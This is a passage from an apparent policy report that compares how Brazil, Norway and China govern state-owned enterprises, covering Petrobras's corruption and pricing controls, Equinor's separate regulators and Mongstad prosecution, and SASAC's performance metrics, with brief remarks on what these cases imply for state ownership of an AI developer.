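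Sete Brasil, which was to supply 28 drilling rigs from Brazilian yards, sought protection from its creditors in 2016 without having delivered one. Petrobras also ordered eight nearly identical platform hulls from a yard in Rio Grande do Sul, then moved part of the work to China when the yard fell behind. Local-content rules were only part of the cause, because the corruption scandal also cut off the yards' credit and cheaper oil reduced the need for rigs. Still, the government responded in 2017 by cutting the local-content minimums for new contracts, and in late 2023 it raised some of them again.

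The *João Cândido*, a tanker that a new yard in Pernambuco built for Petrobras's shipping arm, is the clearest case of a ceremony held before the engineering was ready. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva attended its launch in May 2010, five months before an election. The ship had defective welds and went back to the yard, which took two more years to deliver it. As at Mexico's Olmeca refinery, the ceremony took place when politicians wanted it, but the customer had to wait. Inspections before delivery kept the tanker from carrying oil until the yard had repaired it.

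### How contractors exploited the investment boom

In 2014 investigators revealed the scheme known as Lava Jato, or Operation Car Wash. *Doubling down* (Heller, 2017) describes how Petrobras directors and a group of leading construction companies rigged tenders and awarded contracts at inflated prices. Corrupt officials received more than $2 billion in bribes. Parties in the governing coalition influenced who became a director and received some of the money.

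Political investment goals helped the scheme by producing a stream of very large contracts, with local-content rules that kept many foreign bidders away. They also made it hard to stop a project for being too expensive. An auditor can challenge the price of a purely commercial refinery by asking whether it will earn its money back, but that objection carries less weight if a president has promised the refinery to a region. The estimated cost of the Abreu e Lima refinery in Pernambuco rose from about $2.5 billion to more than $18 billion, a far larger overrun than Olmeca's, and only half of it opened in 2014.

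Theft accounted for the smaller part of Petrobras's losses. Heller puts the company's write-down at $17 billion in direct and indirect losses. In its 2014 accounts, Petrobras attributed 6.2 billion reais to overpayments. It estimated these at 3 percent of the value of the contracts, the bribe rate witnesses had described. It wrote off another 44.6 billion reais because assets, above all unfinished refineries, were worth less than it had spent on them. Brazil's Supreme Court later annulled many of the convictions, including Lula's, largely over jurisdiction and the conduct of the cases.

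Heller also notes that industry experts praised Petrobras as a model of commercial efficiency in the early 2010s. The scheme had stayed hidden despite the company's stock-market listing and good reputation.

### The rules of 2016 and 2017

After Rousseff lost office in 2016, Brazil passed Law 13.303, the State-Owned Enterprises Law. It barred ministers from the boards of state companies, along with anyone who had led a party or worked on an election campaign in the previous three years. At least a quarter of directors had to be independent. If the state wanted a company to do something that a private firm would not, it had to define the obligation in a law or regulation and in a contract, and the company had to publish the cost.

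In 2017, Petrobras's shareholders went further by changing the company's bylaws. When the government directs Petrobras to provide something on worse than market terms, a committee that includes minority directors must calculate the difference, and the government must pay it. The OECD recommends such compensation for public service obligations, and the bylaws also give private owners representation in the calculation.

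Petrobras had also begun to link its fuel prices to the cost of imports, and in July 2017 it started adjusting them as often as daily. The strict version of this policy lasted less than a year. Diesel prices climbed, and in May 2018 truck drivers blocked roads across the country. The government agreed to lower the price, but this time the treasury reimbursed Petrobras and other suppliers at 30 centavos a litre. Pedro Parente, the chief executive of Petrobras, resigned despite the reimbursement.

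The rules survived a harder test under President Jair Bolsonaro, a conservative who had campaigned as pro-market. He replaced one chief executive in 2021 and another in 2022 after fuel price rises, and a third resigned under pressure a few months later. Their successors still raised prices as the world price rose, and in mid-2022 the government cut fuel taxes instead. The president could dismiss the chief executive, but the company's directors had reason to fear legal liability if they sold fuel below cost without compensation.

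### What has changed since 2023

Lula, who had promised to "Brazilianize" fuel prices, returned to the presidency in January 2023. In March a Supreme Court justice suspended the ban on appointing ministers and recent party leaders, and the government used the suspension to fill seats. The full court upheld the ban as constitutional in May 2024, more than a year after it was suspended, but let the appointments already made stand.

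In May 2023 Petrobras dropped strict import pricing. It now sets prices between a ceiling, the price of the customer's best alternative, and a floor, the value Petrobras could get by using the oil another way. The change has a respectable business case. *Petrobras admite surpresa com escalada do petróleo e ainda não definiu reação* (Grandi, 2026) reports Chambriard's argument that closely tracking world prices in 2018 and 2019 lost the company money and market share. If Petrobras charges exactly what imports cost, importers can take its customers and leave its refineries underused.

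The compensation clause applies only when the government orders Petrobras to depart from market terms. If the board calls a low price a commercial decision, there is no order and the government owes no compensation. Minority directors can dispute that description, but outsiders cannot check it because Petrobras publishes no pricing formula.

Dividends caused a more open fight. Petrobras lowered its regular payout from 60 to 45 percent of free cash flow in 2023. In March 2024 the government's directors blocked an extra dividend of 43.9 billion reais, and the company lost about a tenth of its market value in a day. In April the government changed its mind, and shareholders approved half the sum. This was only partly a victory for the private investors, because the finance ministry was short of revenue and wanted its share too. Lula dismissed the chief executive, Jean Paul Prates, in May, and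 Chambriard took over.

### Fuel, dividends and an election in 2026

War between the United States and Iran pushed oil to $120 a barrel in mid-2026, a few months before Brazil's presidential election. The situation was like that of 2011, but the external shock was larger. The government set up a programme that reimburses price cuts per litre. Petrov (2026), in *Petrobras Diesel Subsidy Passes US$900 Million in 2026*, put the diesel subsidy at about 4.7 billion reais by July.

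In September Petrobras raised its diesel price by an average of 1 real a litre but gave distributors an equal discount, so they paid the same as before. The treasury covered the discount for 30 days under a provisional measure, a decree with immediate legal force, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Petrobras eleva preço do diesel às distribuidoras* (2026). This was on top of an earlier subsidy of 1.12 reais a litre. Reuters' *Brazil's Petrobras board approves joining diesel subsidy program* (2026) put total subsidies for diesel, petrol and cooking gas at 9.9 billion reais. The payments follow the principle in the company's bylaws, although they are made through a general programme for diesel producers.

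Flávio Bolsonaro accused the government of using the company's prices and subsidies to win votes, as Correio do Povo reported in *Governo "faz uso eleitoreiro" da Petrobras* (2026). The timing supports the accusation, but governments without an oil company also subsidise fuel in a crisis. Unlike in 2011, a large part of the cost appeared in the federal budget, where voters and parliament could see it. Private shareholders may still have paid for some of it. On October 24, with oil near $117, Petrobras had not decided how to respond to the latest rise.

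Petrobras remained very profitable. Net profit was 39.8 billion reais in the third quarter and dividends came to 15.3 billion, according to Petronotícias' *Petrobrás anuncia lucro de R$ 39,8 bilhões no terceiro trimestre* (2026). Its rule for regular dividends is to pay out 45 percent of free cash flow as long as gross debt stays below the ceiling in its strategic plan (Petrobras, 2026). Investors wanted more, but in August the finance director again ruled out an extra payment and gave priority to ordinary dividends, lower debt and faster investment, as Jornal de Brasília reported in *Diretor da Petrobras volta a descartar dividendo extra* (2026).

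Chambriard has sounded like any other oil executive when the state has threatened Petrobras's income. In August Brazil's oil regulator opened a consultation on a programme to increase competition in the gas market. Petronotícias' *Ao responder sobre gas release* (2026) reports that she told investors that Petrobras was a company, not an NGO, that a company has to make a profit, and that Petrobras might have to review its projects.

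Lula won the runoff on October 25. Petrobras's US-listed shares fell 20 percent before the market opened, but a fund that tracks Brazilian shares fell 26 percent and the private bank Itaú fell 28.5 percent, according to Reuters' *Ações de empresas brasileiras listadas nos EUA despencam após vitória de Lula* (2026). Investors were mainly worried about public finances, so the fall is weak evidence of how much they feared interference at Petrobras. *Como a Petrobras se comporta em anos eleitorais?* (Bocanegra, 2026) showed that Petrobras's shares had roughly doubled earlier in the year under the same president and pricing policy.

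### What patient state money bought

Defenders of state control can point to Petrobras's success with deep-water oil. The company opened a research centre in the 1960s and started a deep-water technology programme in 1986, when few companies could produce oil at such depths. Heller dates its growing deep-water expertise to the decades of military rule, when it had a domestic monopoly. The first pre-salt well took more than a year to drill and cost about $240 million, and a company under pressure for quick returns might have abandoned it.

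The geologists were right about the oil, and the fields now supply most of Petrobras's output. *Petrobras Profit Hits US$7.7B on Record Oil* (Silva, 2026) reports that the company produced a record 3.51 million barrels a day in the third quarter of 2026. That figure probably includes gas, because *Petrobras tem lucro de R$ 39,8 bilhões no 3º trimestre* (Corrêa, 2026) gives an expected average for the year of 3.3 to 3.4 million barrels of oil equivalent. In its 2011 plan, the company overestimated how fast the oil could be extracted and promised 6.4 million on that measure by 2020.

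This is evidence that a state owner can wait, as the dampening hypothesis predicts, but it covers only research. Pressure over deadlines came once there was something to build. When it made the discoveries, the state company already had competitors, private shareholders and commercial partners. Parliament had ended the monopoly in 1997, and foreign companies shared the cost and risk of the early pre-salt wells.

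### How far the restraints worked

Minority shareholders opposed the price controls of 2011 to 2014 by voting against the government's directors and selling their shares, but the controls lasted until oil became cheap. Brazilian company law weakens their case in court, because it lets the controlling shareholder of a mixed-ownership company direct the company towards the public interest that justified its creation.

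American courts had more effect. In 2018 Petrobras agreed to pay $2.95 billion to investors who had sued in New York over the corruption scandal. But the company paid, so its current shareholders bore the cost and the politicians who had influenced its appointments paid nothing. The suit also concerned false statements to investors, so a government that openly announced a wasteful target would have run less risk.

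The rules written after 2016 did better. They have not protected chief executives or kept political allies off the board, but they have made it more expensive for the government to keep fuel cheap, and it paid for much of the cheap fuel in 2018 and 2026. A compensation rule works best when someone can calculate what the company lost, as they can with diesel, which has a world price. A target such as full self-sufficiency in diesel by 2031, described in *Petrobras Targets Full Diesel Self-Sufficiency by 2031* (Silva, 2026), has no such benchmark, and Petrobras can present the refineries it builds to meet the target as ordinary investments.

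The most effective restraint on safety came from outside the company. In May 2023 Brazil's environmental agency, Ibama, refused Petrobras a licence to drill off the mouth of the Amazon, partly because of weaknesses in its plans to rescue wildlife after a spill. Lula publicly attacked the delay, but Ibama did not grant the licence until October 2025, by which time Petrobras had built another wildlife centre and carried out a full emergency exercise. Private shareholders had no reason to ask for these measures, since they also wanted the oil.

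A government stake in an AI developer would probably divide interests in the same way. Private co-owners would object if a minister ordered the company to supply a model below cost, and a rule like Petrobras's could make the government pay. They would have no such objection if a minister wanted a model released early, because that would bring in revenue sooner.

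## Equinor and a commercial mandate with separate regulation

Equinor, called Statoil until 2018, is Norway's national oil company. The Norwegian state owns 67 percent of the shares, far more than Brazil owns of Petrobras, but it tells Equinor to earn money and leaves safety, pollution and energy policy to other public bodies. It does not ask the company to keep petrol cheap or support shipyards. A government could likewise own an AI developer without setting its launch dates. The developer would still have a commercial reason to launch, so another part of the state would need the power to stop a launch.

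### Two categories of company

Norwegian ministries held shares worth 1,296 billion kroner (roughly $130 billion) in 68 companies at the end of 2025, according to *Statens eierrapport 2025*, the government's annual report on state ownership. Equinor, the bank DNB and the telecom company Telenor are among the 20 companies in Category 1, which mainly compete with other firms. The state wants them to earn the highest possible return over time in a sustainable way. Category 2 companies, such as hospitals and theatres, mainly serve public policy goals. The state paid them more than 271 billion kroner in 2025 in grants and for services.

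Some Category 2 companies also run a business that competes in a market. The OECD reports that the state then normally seeks the highest return only from that business. Most managers therefore do not have to weigh profit against policy within one operation.

The *Introduction and summary* to the Norwegian government's 2022 white paper on state ownership policy lists six reasons for owning companies, including emergency preparedness, energy and natural resources, and keeping head offices in Norway. These reasons explain why the state holds shares, but managers do not have to act on them. For example, Equinor's head office stays in Norway whatever the company decides about a particular oil field.

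The state also expects its companies to set climate targets in line with the Paris Agreement and to manage their effects on people and nature. Each board decides how to meet these expectations.

In its 2022 policy, the government also asked Category 2 companies to stop giving senior executives separate bonuses, and it cut the maximum bonus in Category 1 from 50 to 25 percent of salary. It did this to restrain pay, but the change also fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken bonuses where important work is hard to measure. Equinor's executives can still earn a bonus, so they still have some reason to favour what the company measures.

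### What the owner may do

The trade ministry manages most of the Category 1 holdings. It took over the Equinor shares in the early 2020s from the ministry that runs oil policy, so for most of the company's history the same ministry held its shares and set oil policy.

A minister has no authority over Equinor outside the general meeting of shareholders, according to *How state ownership is exercised*, a later part of the Norwegian government's white paper. At that meeting, the state has enough votes to approve the dividend and choose the shareholders' members of the corporate assembly, which elects the board. Because the state holds just over two-thirds of the shares, it can also amend the company's articles alone.

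Between general meetings, officials meet management every quarter. They can ask questions and offer opinions, which the company is free to ignore. The state could legally use the general meeting to order the board to develop a particular field. It is wary of doing so, because an order would blur who is responsible for the result and could make the state liable for it. Directors might also resign.

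Private shareholders in Equinor have more protection than those in Petrobras. Norwegian law forbids the general meeting from giving one shareholder an unreasonable advantage at the expense of the others or of the company. The government acknowledges that this rule matters most when the state wants a company to take on tasks that are not in the company's interest.

A rescue like Pemex's would also be difficult. Under the EEA Agreement, which brings Norway into the EU's single market, the state risks giving illegal aid if it invests in a company that competes in the market on terms no private investor would accept. In any case, Equinor pays money to the state, which received 34.7 billion kroner in dividends and 42.7 billion from share buy-backs in 2025.

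Norway's parliament, the Storting, can instruct the government on how to use the state's shares, but it has no direct relationship with the companies. It must approve any change in the state's stake and any new capital. It also debates the white paper, and the Auditor General reports to it on how ministers manage the shares. According to the Storting's *Innst. 114 S*, a committee report from the 2025–2026 session, the Auditor General accepted that the policy does not expressly require ministries to publish their own assessments of whether companies meet the state's expectations, but pointed out that the same policy promises openness. Members of parliament can read what the state expects of Equinor without learning how well the ministry thinks the company is doing.

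An owner who keeps this much distance may also notice business failures late. Equinor made its US investments without orders from any minister, and its US operations lost $21.5 billion between 2007 and 2019, according to a 2020 report by PwC, an accounting firm that Equinor's board had hired to review them.

### Company, policymaker and regulators

Norway divides responsibility for oil among several bodies.

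| Body | Main task |
|---|---|
| Equinor | Finds, produces and sells oil and gas for profit |
| Trade ministry | Votes the state's shares in Equinor |
| Energy ministry | Sets oil policy and approves plans for new fields |
| Norwegian Offshore Directorate | Gives technical advice and oversees how companies use the resource |
| Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority | Supervises safety and working conditions |
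| Norwegian Environment Agency | Issues pollution permits and inspects sites |
| Økokrim | Investigates and prosecutes serious economic and environmental crime |

Norway created Statoil and the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate in 1972. At first the directorate handled both safety and the management of oil resources. The government moved safety to a separate agency in 2004, so the officials who check for gas leaks no longer work for the body whose goal is for companies to recover as much oil as possible.

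*The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, an early version of a study by Thurber, Hults and Heller, credits this division of roles with providing checks and balances and letting Statoil concentrate on business. But the formal division explains only part of Norway's success. In *Norway's Evolving Champion*, Mark Thurber and Benedicte Tangen Istad trace how Statoil's performance depended on its changing relationship with the government. PESD, the Stanford energy programme that published the work, calls the history "messy and political" and notes that Norway's institutions curbed Statoil's excesses at a few key points. One came in the late 1980s, when Statoil overspent by several billion kroner on expanding its Mongstad refinery, and the chief executive and the board lost their positions.

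Another came in 1985, when the state took direct ownership of a large part of Statoil's interests in oil fields. Those holdings brought in about 243 billion kroner in 2025, seven times Equinor's dividends. The state also taxes oil profits heavily, whichever company earns them. The state therefore still has a financial interest in oil despite separating Equinor from its regulators, because the energy ministry belongs to a government that earns money from almost every field it approves.

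### Whether other countries can copy the model

Norway's success led development institutions to consider recommending that other countries also separate commercial and regulatory functions. Thurber, Hults and Heller (2011), in *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'*, compared ten oil-producing countries that divided these functions in very different ways. They concluded that a country can develop its oil successfully without separating them.

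Separation worked in countries that had both capable institutions and strong political competition. Where a leader faced no real rival, a single body often ran and regulated the business adequately, although this might not survive a change of power. Where skilled officials were scarce, countries could do better by keeping commercial, policy and regulatory work together until they had trained more people. Countries with strong political competition but weak institutions had the hardest time. In Nigeria, the example in the early version of the study, no one could control the whole sector, and separation was often impossible to put into practice.

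An independent regulator needs engineers who can tell when the company is wrong, and a poor country that splits its few engineers among three agencies may leave all three too weak. Separate regulation also works better if opposition politicians can embarrass a government that protects its own company.

In *Reforming National Oil Companies*, Heller, Mahdavi and Schreuder (2014) judged how far each of 12 companies had met the goals its government set for it, looking at exploration, production, the state's share of revenue, agreements with private partners, and the monitoring of operators. They adapted their questionnaire partly from the 2011 study. The table below counts their results by whether the company also acted as a regulator.

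| | High performance | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company also regulates | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Company does not regulate | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The two rows hardly differ, which agrees with the 2011 study, though the scores are not independent evidence because Heller worked on both. Statoil was the only one of the 12 that neither regulated the industry nor spent money on the state's behalf, for example by subsidising fuel or servicing the national debt.

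A high score can also hide serious problems. Angola's Sonangol scored high while regulating its own industry, yet the International Monetary Fund found a gap of more than $31 billion in Angola's public accounts for 2007 to 2010, much of it linked to Sonangol's spending on the government's behalf. Heller and colleagues also did not score accidents, so a country could do well on their measures even if its oil company injured many workers while producing plenty of oil. The findings therefore do not show that a state can safely let a company regulate itself.

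The condition about capable institutions is the most relevant to AI. A country may have strong courts, competitive elections and good oil inspectors but still employ few people who can test a frontier model. Most people with that skill work for the developers. A state that bought an AI company and set up a separate regulator would need to build that expertise outside the company. Otherwise, the regulator would have to rely on the company's own account of its models.

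### Enforcement against Equinor

Norwegian authorities act against Equinor even though the state owns it. The largest recent case concerns pollution at Mongstad, the country's only oil refinery. The Norwegian Environment Agency and the environmental group Bellona reported the refinery in December 2020, and Økokrim opened an investigation in 2021.

In December 2025 the prosecutor Økokrim sent Equinor's refining subsidiary a penalty notice for a fine of 220 million kroner and the confiscation of another 500 million, about $70 million in all. According to Økokrim's *NOK 720 million fine and confiscation for Equinor*, the fine is the second highest ever imposed on a Norwegian company. Prosecutors accuse Equinor of neglecting maintenance for decades, which they say led to oil spills and gas emissions between 2016 and 2021. In the most serious incident, 40 tonnes of gas escaped, containing a high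 concentration of toxic hydrogen sulphide. Økokrim believes the gas could have killed several workers and that only luck prevented it.

Equinor rejected the notice, which sent the case to court, and it disputes the prosecutor's claim of decades of neglect. Equinor (2025) said that it had discovered and reported the discharges itself, and denied saving money through poor maintenance. The trial opened on September 1, 2026, and was scheduled for seven weeks. Hovland (2026), in *Økokrim har gitt Equinor bot på 720 millionar kroner*, reports that the company denied five of the six charges and accepted partial guilt for a 78,000-litre spill of naphtha, a light petroleum liquid, in 2018. Its lawyer argued that no one can prevent every fault in a plant with 2,000 kilometres of pipes above ground, and said that annual maintenance spending was 1 to 2 billion kroner.

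If the prosecutor is right, Mongstad is an example of the multitask problem in a company with no political targets. Spending on pipes appears in the accounts every year, but corrosion may go unnoticed for a decade. A manager who wants higher returns therefore has a reason to postpone maintenance, whether the shareholder is a pension fund or a ministry.

The penalty may also be too small to change that calculation. Økokrim bases the amounts on the costs it believes Equinor saved. Suppose the company saved 500 million kroner and risked a penalty of 720 million. Neglect would then save money on average unless the chance of punishment was above 69 percent, leaving aside interest, lost production and reputational damage. Through its shares, the state would also bear about 480 million of the penalty, and private shareholders would bear the other 240 million. The full 720 million is less than 1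 percent of what the state received from Equinor in dividends and buy-backs in 2025.

The other well-known case is a fire at Hammerfest LNG, Equinor's plant for liquefying natural gas on the Arctic island of Melkøya. On September 28, 2020, filters in the air intake of a gas turbine overheated and caught fire. The safety regulator found several serious breaches of the rules. The plant did not reopen until mid-2022, so Equinor missed months of very high gas prices. Because the plant needed extensive repairs, the delay is weak evidence of whether Equinor would have kept a working plant closed over a safety doubt.

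Melkøya came into dispute again in September 2026, when Bellona and some of Equinor's employees filed a criminal complaint over conditions at the plant (Tveitdal, 2026, *Equinor anmeldes av egne ansatte og Bellona*). They allege that more than 50 people were injured, and Bellona says its material shows missing protective equipment and possible exposure to dangerous chemicals. In a smaller case the same month, Equinor admitted that it had illegally sent eight tonnes of hazardous waste to Belgium, which the Environment Agency blamed on a lack of knowledge (Vadla, 2026, *Equinor sendte åtte tonn farlig avfall til Belgia*).

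These cases answer the simplest worry about state ownership, that regulators will not act against the state's own company. The agency that reported Mongstad belongs to the same state that owns two-thirds of Equinor, and the prosecutor publicly accused the company of serious crime. It is harder to tell whether Norway is as strict with Equinor as it would be with a private refiner, because that would take statistics on many public and private operators. Enforcement was slow. The maintenance charge covers 2001 to 2023, and the penalty notice came almost five years after the first reports.

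### Commercial pressure under a commercial mandate

In June 2026 Equinor (2026) promised investors "more energy, growing cash flow and superior returns". It doubled its share buy-backs for the year to $3 billion and aimed to raise production by 150,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day, to 2.3 million by 2030. It plans to put about 60 percent of its investment in 2028 to 2030 into the Norwegian shelf and 30 percent into oil and gas abroad, leaving roughly 10 percent for everything else. A private oil company could have published the same plan. Equinor's 2030 target differs from Pemex's mainly in that Equinor's management set it to please shareholders.

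The company has also retreated from renewable energy. In February 2025 it halved its planned spending on renewable and low-carbon projects over the next few years and dropped its aim of devoting half of its investment to them by 2030. It had commercial grounds, because offshore wind had become more expensive. The business became riskier in April, when the US government halted construction of Equinor's Empire Wind project off New York for about a month. The Norwegian government has its own climate goals and expects its companies to follow the Paris Agreement, but it did not order Equinor to reverse the cut. Equinor's board decides what to do when the government's expectations conflict with the return target.

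Climate policy then has to come from the energy ministry. Greenpeace and the youth group Natur og Ungdom challenged the ministry's approval of three North Sea developments, Breidablikk, Tyrving and Yggdrasil, and in November 2026 Norway's Supreme Court ruled against the ministry. According to the court's own summary, *Godkjenning av planer for utbygging og drift av petroleumsforekomster kjent ugyldig* (2026), all eleven judges agreed that the state must assess the emissions from burning the oil and gas before it approves a field. By six votes to five, they also required it to consider those emissions together with those from other existing and approved fields. The ministry had not done this, so the approvals were invalid.

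The oil companies were not parties to the case, so they do not automatically lose their permits, but the ministry must reconsider those permits. Breidablikk, which Equinor operates, and Tyrving are already producing, according to *Energy minister can still develop Norway's oil and gas industry* (Norway's News in English, 2026). Yggdrasil should start next year. Most members of parliament still support the industry.

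The state wanted the oil regardless of which company produced it, and the ministry made the same mistake in its approvals for Equinor and for Aker BP, a private company that operates Tyrving and Yggdrasil. Favouritism towards Equinor therefore does not explain the faulty approvals.

Equinor's recent record therefore gives little support to either the dampening or the redirection hypothesis. With a return target, private co-owners and a fairly hard budget constraint, it behaves much like other large oil companies. An AI developer with the same mandate would probably release models about as fast as its private rivals, as its owner would have instructed. A regulator would have to impose any delay for safety, and it would need the power to act before a release. Norwegian prosecutors can confiscate what they believe Equinor saved at Mongstad, but the refinery has already spilled the oil. The ministry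 can also reassess Breidablikk, though the field has been producing since 2023.

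## How China scores the managers of its central enterprises

Norway asks Equinor for a financial return and leaves its other goals to other public bodies, whereas China gives most of its goals to the same managers, who run its central state-owned enterprises (SOEs). China's central government administers these companies, which include the electricity company State Grid and the telecom company China Mobile. Their managers have to make a profit, save energy, pay for research and build up new industries, and the state gives them a score that covers much of this work.

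The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), founded in 2003, acts as owner of about 100 non-financial central SOEs. They held assets of 99.3 trillion yuan (about $14.7 trillion) at the end of August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's central SOEs set priorities in push to sharpen core competitiveness* (2026). In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an owner can get managers to attend to a neglected duty by measuring and rewarding it too. SASAC has been adding measures to its evaluations of managers for two decades, so its record is evidence on whether this works.

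### Who hires, scores and pays

The Communist Party appoints, transfers and dismisses the heads of central SOEs through the same cadre management system it uses for provincial officials. According to Leutert and Zhu's *Red and Green*, the party's Central Organization Department and higher party bodies together choose the leaders of the largest "core" companies, whose heads rank with vice-ministers. SASAC chooses the leaders of the other companies, but it grades the leaders of both groups every year. At State Grid, a core company, SASAC therefore grades the managers but does not decide what job they get next.

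Boards have less authority than the OECD's guidelines recommend. They cannot select senior managers, assess them or set their pay. The party secretary, the chair and the general manager run the company, and one person often holds two of these posts.

SASAC is also small for its task. It had 555 authorised posts in 2003 and 636 in 2018, while the average central SOE grew from 82 subsidiaries to 408 between 2003 and 2016. With 100 groups, that would be about 60 subsidiaries for every SASAC post. Lin and his co-authors' argument about owners who cannot tell bad luck from bad management is therefore quite relevant to SASAC.

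The annual grade affects pay, and a poor one can cost a manager a large share of a modest income. Under reforms from 2014, an executive's basic salary is about twice the previous year's average employee wage, and performance pay can add at most twice the basic salary, according to Macao News' *China’s state-owned enterprises show improved performances over the past five years*. If the average wage is 150,000 yuan, the basic salary is 300,000 and the annual maximum is 900,000 (about $134,000). Several top executives earned slightly less than 1 million yuan in 2024. A bonus for the whole term of office can add up to 30 percent of the salary earned over that term, according to *央企负责人将面临分类考核*, a report on the 2016 rules in the newspaper 经济参考报.

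Managers' careers are harder to link to the score. Leutert and Zhu studied 92 leaders of some 20 power companies from 2003 to 2022. Their data have one observation for each leader in each year of office, or about 600. Of 86 departures, 41 were retirements or removals, 31 were moves to another SOE, and only 13 were moves to a post in central or local government. Almost 18 percent of the observations were of leaders past the official retirement age of 60. They conclude that the hope of promotion may motivate these managers less than it motivates other officials.

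The party can still reward managers with a bigger company to run, or move them elsewhere if they are in its way. It transferred power-company leaders to other SOEs 5 times in the decade before Xi Jinping took office in 2012 and 26 times in the decade after.

### From total profit to "one profit, five ratios"

SASAC at first judged companies by total profit, meaning profit before income tax, and by whether they preserved and increased the value of state assets. Total profit tends to rise with the amount invested, so managers could improve it by making the company bigger. In 2010 SASAC therefore added economic value added (EVA):

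EVA = operating profit after tax − (capital employed × cost of capital)

Suppose a company puts 10 billion yuan into a plant that adds 400 million a year to its after-tax profit. If the cost of capital is 6 percent, the plant has to earn 600 million a year to cover it, so EVA falls by 200 million. A manager would therefore build the plant if scored on profit but not if scored only on EVA.

In April 2019 SASAC replaced total profit with net profit and sorted profit targets into tiers. The financial journalists 陈 and 全 (2019) report in *国资委五方面发力助推中央企业高质量发展* that a company reached the top tier that year if it aimed to raise net profit and EVA by more than 7 percent or to a record level. It earned extra points if it met the target. The central SOEs had a collective target of raising net profit by 9 percent, even though they also had to absorb more than 200 billion yuan in profit lost to policies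 such as cheaper mobile data and cheaper electricity for business. They had to earn that money elsewhere, whereas Petrobras's bylaws would have entitled it to compensation for such orders.

The current formula, "one profit, five ratios", dates from 2023. It kept total profit from the previous formula and replaced net profit with return on equity, one of the five ratios.

| Indicator | How to calculate it | What raises the score |
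|---|---|---|
| Total profit | Income minus costs, before income tax | Higher profit, including profit from expansion |
| Cash collection ratio | Cash received from sales ÷ revenue | Making customers pay on time |
| Return on equity | Net profit ÷ shareholders' equity | Earning more on the owners' money |
| Research intensity | Research and development spending ÷ revenue | Spending more on research |
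| Labour productivity | Value added ÷ number of employees | Producing more value per worker, or employing fewer |
| Debt-to-asset ratio | Total liabilities ÷ total assets | Borrowing less |

The ratios make it harder for a company to improve one indicator at the expense of another. A company can raise its return on equity by borrowing instead of using its owners' money, but that worsens its debt ratio. It can book more profit by selling to customers who may never pay, but then its cash collection falls. None of the six indicators covers safety, which affects the assessment through deductions and vetoes.

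### The scheme in 2026

"One profit, five ratios" still applies in 2026. SASAC wants the six indicators to improve overall and the companies' value added to keep growing, if possible as fast as the national economy (江, 2026, *国资委:扎实做好新央企组建和战略性重组*). The second goal is demanding, because central SOEs' value added grew only 1.4 percent in the first eleven months of 2025 (江, 2025, *国资委明确2026年央企五大重点任务*), while the government was aiming for national growth of around 5 percent.

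In September 2026 SASAC presented its plan for 2026 to 2030, which has its own five quantitative indicators. 经济参考报's *十五五”央企布局优化方向明晰 新兴产业扩能提质* (2026) lists them as value added, EVA, value added from strategic emerging industries, brand value and "functional value", which presumably means a company's contribution to state goals. SASAC wants to give less weight to revenue and other measures of size.

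An investment can raise a company's value added while lowering its EVA. Value added is the value of a company's output minus what it buys from suppliers, so it includes wages, taxes and the wear on equipment as well as profit. Unlike EVA, it does not deduct a charge for capital. The plant in the earlier example would reduce EVA by 200 million yuan but raise value added by at least its profit. Giving value added more weight may therefore revive the incentive to expand that SASAC tried to curb in 2010.

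The scoring rules are also changing. SASAC is developing a way to evaluate how well companies fulfil their "strategic missions" and will set indicators and targets for each company, the journalist 万 (2026) reports in *国务院国资委：国有企业考核进一步突出质量效益、战略使命、价值创造的导向*. In November a SASAC deputy director said that progress on reform would continue to add or subtract points, according to 第一财经's *国务院国资委：央企改革成效将继续纳入经营业绩考核加减分项* (2026). A manager in 2026 therefore works with six common indicators, some individual ones and a growing set of adjustments.

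In early 2024, during a long fall in Chinese shares, SASAC said it would also assess how central SOEs managed the market value of their listed subsidiaries, as the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported. Formal guidance followed that December, and managing market value is again among the tasks for 2026, according to 刘 (2025), in *国资央企市值管理步入价值创造新阶段*. This gives managers a reason to care about minority shareholders, although those shareholders cannot choose the managers.

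#### Research spending and losses

Research spending counts in a manager's favour because it raises the company's research intensity, and because SASAC's 2019 rules allow the agency to add it back to profit when scoring companies that depend heavily on technology. A company that earns 10 billion yuan after spending 2 billion on research can then score as if it had earned 12 billion, so its managers have no reason to cut research to improve this year's profit.

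However, both measures reward spending and barely reflect the quality of the research. They may also affect when companies spend. Central SOEs spent 890 billion yuan on research in the first eleven months of 2025, according to 刘 (2025), in *2026年,中央企业将更好催生新质生产力*, and about 1.1 trillion over the full year. They therefore spent roughly 210 billion in December, about two and a half times the average of the earlier months. Some of the December increase is probably ordinary year-end accounting, but a rush to meet annual targets would produce the same pattern.

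Managers have less protection when a new business loses money. Under the 2016 rules, SASAC keeps a list of special tasks, including the development of important strategic industries, and makes "appropriate" allowance if one of them seriously affects current results. The allowance is at SASAC's discretion and has no fixed size. The rule for venture-capital funds is clearer. Since late 2024, SASAC has told central SOEs to judge a fund by its long-term overall return, not by a single failed project or bad year. These funds held nearly 100 billion yuan by the end of 2025, which is little compared with the 2.5 trillion yuan that central SOEs invested in emerging industries that year.

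#### Targets for 2030

By 2030, central SOEs have to raise the share of their value added that comes from "strategic emerging industries" by 5 percentage points. This official category includes information technology, new energy, new materials and advanced equipment. They also have to increase research spending by more than 7 percent a year, in line with a national target, and SASAC hopes to raise basic research to at least 15 percent of that spending. Central SOEs planned to invest about 2 trillion yuan in water, power, computing, communications, pipeline and logistics networks in 2026. SASAC has a separate campaign for artificial intelligence.

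Progress toward the research target was slow at first, with research spending up only 2.7 percent in the first eight months of 2026. Research intensity, which is research spending as a share of revenue, still rose by 0.1 percentage points, so revenue either fell or grew more slowly than research spending.

The shift to emerging industries is much further along. 中国证券报's *推动央企培育新兴支柱产业文件正在起草* (2026) reports that their share of central SOEs' investment rose from 22 percent at the start of the 2021–2025 plan to over 40 percent. At the oil company China National Petroleum, their share of revenue rose from 14.7 to 25.1 percent, according to 经济参考报's *创新力持续增强 央企世界一流建设稳中有进* (2026). An oil company can raise that figure without building new businesses, by reclassifying old ones or selling less oil. At the forum where these numbers appeared, a deputy general manager of the aluminium company Chinalco insisted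 that innovation must ultimately produce cash flow and profit. His remark suggests that managers still feel commercial pressure alongside the political targets.

### Energy targets and the single-incident veto

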